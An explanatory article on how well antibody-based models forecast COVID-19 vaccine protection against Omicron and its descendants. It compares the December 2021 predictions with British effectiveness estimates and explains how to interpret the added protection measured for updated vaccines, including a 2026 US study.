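*Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against Omicron and Delta hospitalisation* (Stowe, Andrews and colleagues, 2022) found that English estimates for Delta were fairly robust to incidental cases, so these cases probably explain little of the waning that researchers measured in 2021. The definition of a COVID-19 admission mattered much more with Omicron, because it caused milder illness and spread so widely. These are the team's estimates for people aged 18 to 64 after a third dose.

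| Definition of a severe Omicron case | Peak effectiveness | 15 weeks or more after the dose | Fall in points | Growth in relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any admission through emergency care | 82.4% | 53.6% | 29 | 2.6-fold |
| At least two days, with a respiratory illness as the main diagnosis | 90.9% | 67.4% | 24 | 3.6-fold |
| As above, with oxygen, ventilation or intensive care | 97.1% | 75.9% | 21 | 8.3-fold |

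Stowe and colleagues concluded that stricter definitions raise estimates of protection and reduce waning. The estimates clearly rise, but waning is smaller only in percentage points, since relative risk grew most under the strictest definition. Stricter definitions remove incidental cases but leave too few patients to measure waning precisely. The interval for the 75.9% estimate, which uses the strictest definition, runs from 15.8% to 93.1%.

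## Predicting protection against Omicron and from updated vaccines

Before late 2021, researchers had tested their forecasts only on variants that vaccinated people's antibodies still neutralised fairly well. Omicron was a harder test. Scientists first detected it in Botswana and South Africa, and on 26 November 2021 the World Health Organization named it a variant of concern, partly because its spike protein had so many mutations. Forecasters were much better at predicting protection against Omicron once laboratories had tested it than at foreseeing that such a variant would emerge.

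### Could anyone have foreseen Omicron?

Many people had warned that the virus might change. In December 2020 the FDA listed spike mutations among the gaps in its knowledge, and news reports in June 2021 made lasting protection conditional on the virus not evolving much. In August, Cromer, Steain and colleagues (2021) forecast in *SARS-CoV-2 variants* that boosters should prevent severe outcomes, but only for the variants then known and "at least in the medium term". None of these warnings included a probability or the size of the change to expect, so they are hard to score. In June, Deepta Bhattacharya said he didn't expect a variant to make boosters necessary, which was a clearer forecast but turned out to be wrong.

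Vaccine companies prepared mainly for variants they already knew. According to the review *COVID-19 vaccine update*, Moderna developed boosters based on Beta, on Delta and on combinations of strains, and AstraZeneca began a trial of a Beta vaccine in June 2021. *Safety and immunogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 variant mRNA vaccine boosters in healthy adults* (Choi, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported early results from Moderna's trial that September. AstraZeneca ended its trial in February 2022, after Omicron had become the main strain.

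A forecaster in October 2021 could reasonably have expected another variant, but earlier variants gave little reason to expect one that escaped antibodies as well as Omicron did. Gardner and Kilpatrick (2024), in *Predicting Vaccine Effectiveness for Hospitalization and Symptomatic Disease for Novel SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, estimate that antibodies neutralised Alpha about 1.5 times less well than the original virus, and Beta, the most evasive variant before Omicron, about six times less well. For BA.1, the first form of Omicron to spread widely, they later estimated an 18.5-fold drop, about three times that for Beta.

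A conditional forecast was still possible, because researchers already had a method for calculating how much protection would remain after a 10-fold, 20-fold or 40-fold loss of neutralisation.

### From a laboratory result to a forecast

The method adds one step to the antibody curve that Khoury's group published in May 2021. A laboratory measures how well vaccinated people's blood neutralises the original virus and the new variant, then divides the first titre by the second to get the fold drop. In *Omicron extensively but incompletely escapes Pfizer BNT162b2 neutralization*, the average titre among people given Pfizer's vaccine was 1,963 against an early strain and 89 against Omicron, a 22-fold drop (16 to 30).

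The forecaster then lowers the vaccine's average titre by this factor. On a logarithmic scale this is a subtraction, which Chen and colleagues had used for Delta:

μ against the variant = μ at the start − log₁₀(2) × t ÷ h − log₁₀(fold drop)

This is the formula for waning from the 2021 forecast with a new final term. The last step is to read the protection at the new average titre from the curve.

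The method uses the same curve for Omicron, so it assumes that a given titre against Omicron protects against Omicron as well as the same titre against the original virus protected against that virus. Cromer and colleagues' August paper gave some support for this, with a correlation of 0.81 between neutralisation and protection across earlier variants, but none of those variants was nearly as evasive as Omicron. The method also applies the same fold drop to everyone, which looked reasonable because the 22-fold drop was the same in vaccinated people with and without an earlier infection.

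*A meta-analysis of Early Results to predict Vaccine efficacy against Omicron* (Khoury, Steain and colleagues, 2021) combined 175 measurements from the first four laboratory studies and estimated a 9.7-fold drop (5.5 to 17.1) in titres against Omicron. The table follows its calculation for Pfizer's vaccine, with titres given as multiples of the average in recovered patients.

| Step | Two doses, six months later | Soon after an mRNA booster |
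|---|---|---|
| Titre at the start | 2.4 | 12.0 |
| After waning, with a half-life of 108 days | 0.74 | 12.0 |
| After the 9.7-fold drop | 0.077 | 1.2 |
| Predicted efficacy, symptomatic disease | 28% | 86% |
| Predicted efficacy, severe disease | 71% | 98% |

For the two-dose group, waning lowers the titre 3.2-fold and immune escape lowers it a further 9.7-fold, a total of 31-fold. Boosted people start with a titre five times as high as the two-dose peak, and it has had no time to wane. Even against Omicron, they have slightly more neutralising antibody than recovered patients had against the original virus.

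### The forecasts of December 2021

The first laboratory results appeared on 7 December, and several groups published forecasts that month. Khoury and colleagues predicted that six months after two doses, protection against symptomatic disease would be 7.5% for AstraZeneca's vaccine, 28.1% for Pfizer's and 40.4% for Moderna's.

*SARS-CoV-2 Omicron has extensive but incomplete escape of Pfizer BNT162b2 elicited neutralization*, an earlier version of the 22-fold study, used the same curve. It predicted 35% efficacy against symptomatic disease (20 to 50) and 77% against severe disease (42 to 93) for vaccinated people with no earlier infection. For vaccinated people who had also been infected, it predicted 73% and 95%.

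Gardner and Kilpatrick posted a forecast on 11 December, three days after they obtained the first data. They used a 39-fold drop and fitted their own curve to effectiveness estimates for several vaccines and earlier variants.

In *Report 48*, a study from Imperial College London, Hogan, Wu and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from early estimates of effectiveness against Omicron to infer how far neutralisation must have fallen. They estimated that it was 4.5-fold (3.1 to 7.1) lower than for Delta. Since Cromer and colleagues had put the drop for Delta at 3.9-fold, this implies a total drop of about 18-fold, close to the 18.5-fold that later laboratory studies suggested. Hogan, Wu and colleagues predicted that 60 days after a Pfizer booster, protection against hospital admission would be 80.1% if antibodies declined as fast as after the second dose, and 85.9% if they declined half as fast.

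Not all of these forecasts were blind. In their paper of 17 December, Khoury and colleagues already compared their predictions with the first British estimates. But they had fixed the curve's parameters in earlier work and took the fold drop from laboratory data, so they had little room to adjust the result.

### How the forecasts scored

*Effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccines against the Omicron (B.1.1.529) variant* gave the first British estimates. Andrews, Stowe and colleagues used a test-negative design, as the Qatari researchers had, but they had only 581 Omicron cases. By March 2022, Andrews, Stowe and Lopez Bernal (2022) had 886,774. The UK Health Security Agency published the first estimates for hospital admission in *SARS-CoV-2 variants of concern and variants under investigation in England* (2021) and later updated them.

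The next table compares these estimates with Khoury and colleagues' predictions for Pfizer's vaccine. The interval for the first two-dose estimate comes from the review *The Impact of Evolving SARS-CoV-2 Mutations and Variants on COVID-19 Vaccines*. The hospital estimates combine different vaccines, except the later booster estimate.

| Outcome and timing | Predicted (95% interval) | First British estimate | Later British estimate |
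|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic, about six months after two doses | 28.1% (12.8 to 46.9) | 34.2% (−5.0 to 58.7) | 8.8% (7.0 to 10.5) |
| Symptomatic, soon after a booster | 86.2% (72.6 to 94) | 75.5% (56.1 to 86.3) | 67.2% (66.5 to 67.8) |
| Severe disease or admission, about six months after two doses | 70.9% (32.9 to 91.5) | 52% (21 to 71) | 25% to 35% |
| Severe disease or admission, soon after a booster | 98.2% (90.2 to 99.7) | 88% (78 to 93) | about 90% |

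The forecasts agreed fairly well with the first estimates, but the wide intervals made agreement likely. Compared with the later estimates, all four predictions were too high. Both predictions for symptomatic disease were about 19 percentage points too high, and the later estimates lay outside their intervals. The prediction for admission six months after two doses was too high by at least 36 points.

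The error for hospital admission after a booster is only 8 percentage points, but it means more than five times as many boosted people would be admitted as predicted.

The forecasts were still useful for the decision at hand. They correctly predicted that two doses would prevent few symptomatic Omicron infections after six months, that protection against severe disease would be higher, and that a booster based on the original virus would restore much of the lost protection. The prediction of 7.5% for AstraZeneca's vaccine was nearly right, since Andrews and colleagues found no effect from 20 weeks after the second dose onward.

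Hogan and colleagues predicted protection against hospital admission well. Their predictions for day 60, 80.1% and 85.9%, lie between UKHSA's estimates of 90% soon after a Pfizer booster and 75% after 10 to 14 weeks. However, they had the advantage of using early effectiveness data.

Gardner and Kilpatrick scored their own method in 2024 and found every prediction within 10 percentage points of the observed value. The average error was 3.0 points for hospital admission and 6.4 for symptomatic disease. But some of the predictions they scored differed from those they had published in December 2021. For Pfizer recipients whose immunity had waned, the 2024 paper lists a predicted effectiveness of 46.5% against admission, whereas the original forecast was 63.1%. If 46.5% was within 10 points of the observed value, 63.1% was at least 6 points too high. For symptomatic disease, the original forecast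 of almost no protection was closer to the British figure of 8.8% than the revised prediction of 17.5% was. The 2024 results are good evidence for the method, but they overstate how accurate the published forecast was.

The observed values also contain errors. A Danish study estimated effectiveness against Omicron infection at −76.5% three to five months after two Pfizer doses. This is more likely due to differences in exposure, testing or earlier infection between vaccinated and unvaccinated people than to vaccination greatly increasing people's risk. Similar differences may have lowered the British estimates, whose narrow intervals account only for chance. The forecasts could therefore have overestimated protection by less than the comparison with these estimates suggests.

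Antibody titres also could not show how dangerous Omicron was. UKHSA estimated that an infected person was about a third as likely to be admitted to hospital with Omicron as with Delta. Anyone forecasting admissions needed this estimate as well as the vaccine's effectiveness, but the estimate became available only after many people had fallen ill.

### The inputs were worse than the curve

Most of Khoury and colleagues' errors came from three inputs. The 9.7-fold drop was too small. The half-life of 108 days was too long for the first six months, as it had been in the earlier forecasts. The booster titre of 12.0 came from people who had had COVID-19 before their booster, so it was probably too high for people who had not.

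Gardner and Kilpatrick's later figures can replace all three inputs. They estimated the drop at 18.5-fold and the decline over six months or more at about eightfold, and found that a Pfizer booster raised titres to an estimated 3.2 times the two-dose peak, or 7.6 on the recovered-patient scale. With these inputs, the curve from May 2021 gives 7% protection against symptomatic disease six months after two doses and 67% soon after a booster. The later British estimates were 8.8% and 67.2%. For severe disease, the curve gives 35% and 94%, compared with British estimates of 25% to 35% and about 90% against hospital admission.

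This calculation benefits from hindsight, and the close agreement must be partly luck. But the new inputs are antibody measurements, which nobody had adjusted to match the British data. The result suggests that the curve remained accurate for a virus far more evasive than the one it was fitted to, and that better laboratory data would have produced better forecasts.

Some of those data existed in December 2021. Replacing only the 9.7-fold drop with the 22-fold drop would have lowered the predictions for symptomatic disease from 28% to 15% and from 86% to 73%. Andrews and colleagues also cited reductions of 20- to 40-fold. Khoury and colleagues sensibly averaged several laboratories, since the available estimates ran from 2-fold to more than 20-fold and any one could be wrong. Gardner and Kilpatrick suggest a better approach, which is to use laboratories that test several variants with the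 same method. The drop for one variant differed between studies by a factor of five to ten, but the differences between variants were much more consistent.

The curve predicted the decline in protection after a booster less accurately. With the later inputs and a half-life of 108 days, it predicts that protection against symptomatic disease falls from 67% to about 57% in ten weeks, but Andrews and colleagues estimated 45.7% for people at least ten weeks past a Pfizer booster.

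### Why 55% cannot be compared with 95%

Omicron's descendants soon made the original vaccine even less protective. *Plasma after both SARS-CoV-2 boosted vaccination and COVID-19 potently neutralizes BQ.1.1* pools studies of boosted people and reports that neutralization dropped 11-fold for BA.4 and BA.5, 32-fold for BQ.1.1 and 72-fold for XBB.1. With a booster titre of 7.6, the curve predicts 77%, 54% and 35% protection, respectively, against symptomatic disease soon after the dose.

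Updated vaccines are designed to limit this loss by raising antibodies against a more recent variant. Pfizer and Moderna began trials of Omicron-specific vaccines in late January 2022, and manufacturers have since updated their vaccines repeatedly. The antibody method still applies, but it now has to account for the immunity people already have before the injection. In the pooled studies, people who had been both boosted and infected had an average titre of 314 against BQ.1.1, compared with 118 in people who had only been boosted.

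In the 2020 trials, hardly anyone in the placebo group had immunity to the virus. Today's comparison group consists of people who skipped the latest dose, most of whom have already been infected, vaccinated or both. Studies therefore measure the protection that the new dose adds:

added protection = 1 − (1 − protection with the new dose) ÷ (1 − protection without it)

Suppose earlier infections and vaccinations already prevent 80 of every 100 hospital admissions that would occur in people with no immunity. If the updated vaccine prevents 55% of the remaining 20, 9 are left. Its measured effectiveness is 55%, but people who receive it have 91% protection in total. If earlier immunity prevented only half of admissions, the same 55% would correspond to total protection of about 78%.

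The most recent American figures come from a study by CDC researchers and others in ten states. ABC News' *What to know about COVID-19 study that was finally published* (2026) reports that the 2025–26 vaccine lowered the risk of hospital admission with COVID-19 by 55% and of emergency department or urgent care visits by 50%. The study covered adults without weakened immune systems in the autumn and winter of 2025. The researchers did not account for earlier infections or vaccinations, and noted that the results may therefore show protection added to any that people already had.

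The CDC was due to publish the study in its weekly report in March 2026 but blocked it. Jay Bhattacharya, the agency's acting director, questioned the test-negative design. The researchers published the study in JAMA Network Open in June, using the same design. The design has weaknesses, and the researchers acknowledged that some patients may have been in hospital for other reasons and that some vaccination records may have been incomplete. But British researchers also used it to measure protection against Omicron, and it is useful in a country without a single national health database. The weaknesses make the 55% estimate approximate, but they don't justify disregarding it.

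### Is the decline predictable from one season to the next?

Protection after a third dose fell within months once Omicron was spreading.

| Group and outcome | Soon after the third dose | Later |
|---|---|---|
| England, adults, symptomatic disease | 67% at 2–4 weeks | 46% at 10 weeks or more |
| England, aged 65 or over, symptomatic disease | 65% at 2–4 weeks | 31% at 10 weeks or more |
| England, hospital admission | about 90% | about 75% at 10–14 weeks |
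| United States, hospital admission | 85% within 3 months | 55% after 3 months |

All four rows are for Pfizer's original vaccine, and the American figures come from a study cited in *COVID-19 Vaccine Booster Strategies for Omicron SARS-CoV-2 Variant*. Based on the four rows, it is reasonable to expect an updated dose to lose much of its added benefit within a season, but they can't be used to predict reliably how fast protection would wane with a different vaccine, a different variant and a population with far more immunity from infection.

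The American results for 2025–26 do not show that rate either, because the 55% and 50% are averages over an autumn and winter, and an average can hide a decline, as Pfizer's 91.3% did in April 2021. Estimating protection over shorter periods requires many patients, and the researchers said that low numbers of vaccinations and admissions had limited some of their analyses.

Added protection can also fall much further than total protection. If a person's earlier immunity gives 50% protection against symptomatic disease and an updated dose triples their neutralising titre, their protection rises to 81% on the 2021 curve, so the added protection is 61%. If their titre later falls to 1.2 times what it would have been without the dose, they still have 56% protection, but the added protection is only 12%. Measured effectiveness can therefore approach zero while vaccinated people remain fairly well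 protected. It can also fall because people who skipped the dose catch the virus and gain immunity.

A forecaster would therefore need to know how protected people are before the season starts. In *Variant-specific antibody correlates of protection against SARS-CoV-2 Omicron symptomatic and overall infections*, a fourfold higher titre was associated with 28% less symptomatic disease from BA.1 and 43% to 57% less from BA.2, another early form of Omicron. Both results are compatible with the 2021 curve, on which a fourfold rise in titre cuts the risk by about half in someone who starts with 20% protection, but by only about a fifth in someone who starts with 5%. So the same rise after vaccination could produce quite different effectiveness in two seasons.

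How fast antibodies decline is uncertain too, since Kumar and colleagues' estimate of the antibody half-life after a vaccine updated for KP.2 more than tripled with a different choice of curve. A forecaster in 2026 can predict with some confidence that an updated vaccine's added protection will shrink over the months after the injection, and that it will be larger against hospital admission than against mild illness for most of that time. Predicting how much will remain in a particular month, such as the sixth, would require monthly estimates from several seasons and early measurements of antibodies against the variant that is spreading.
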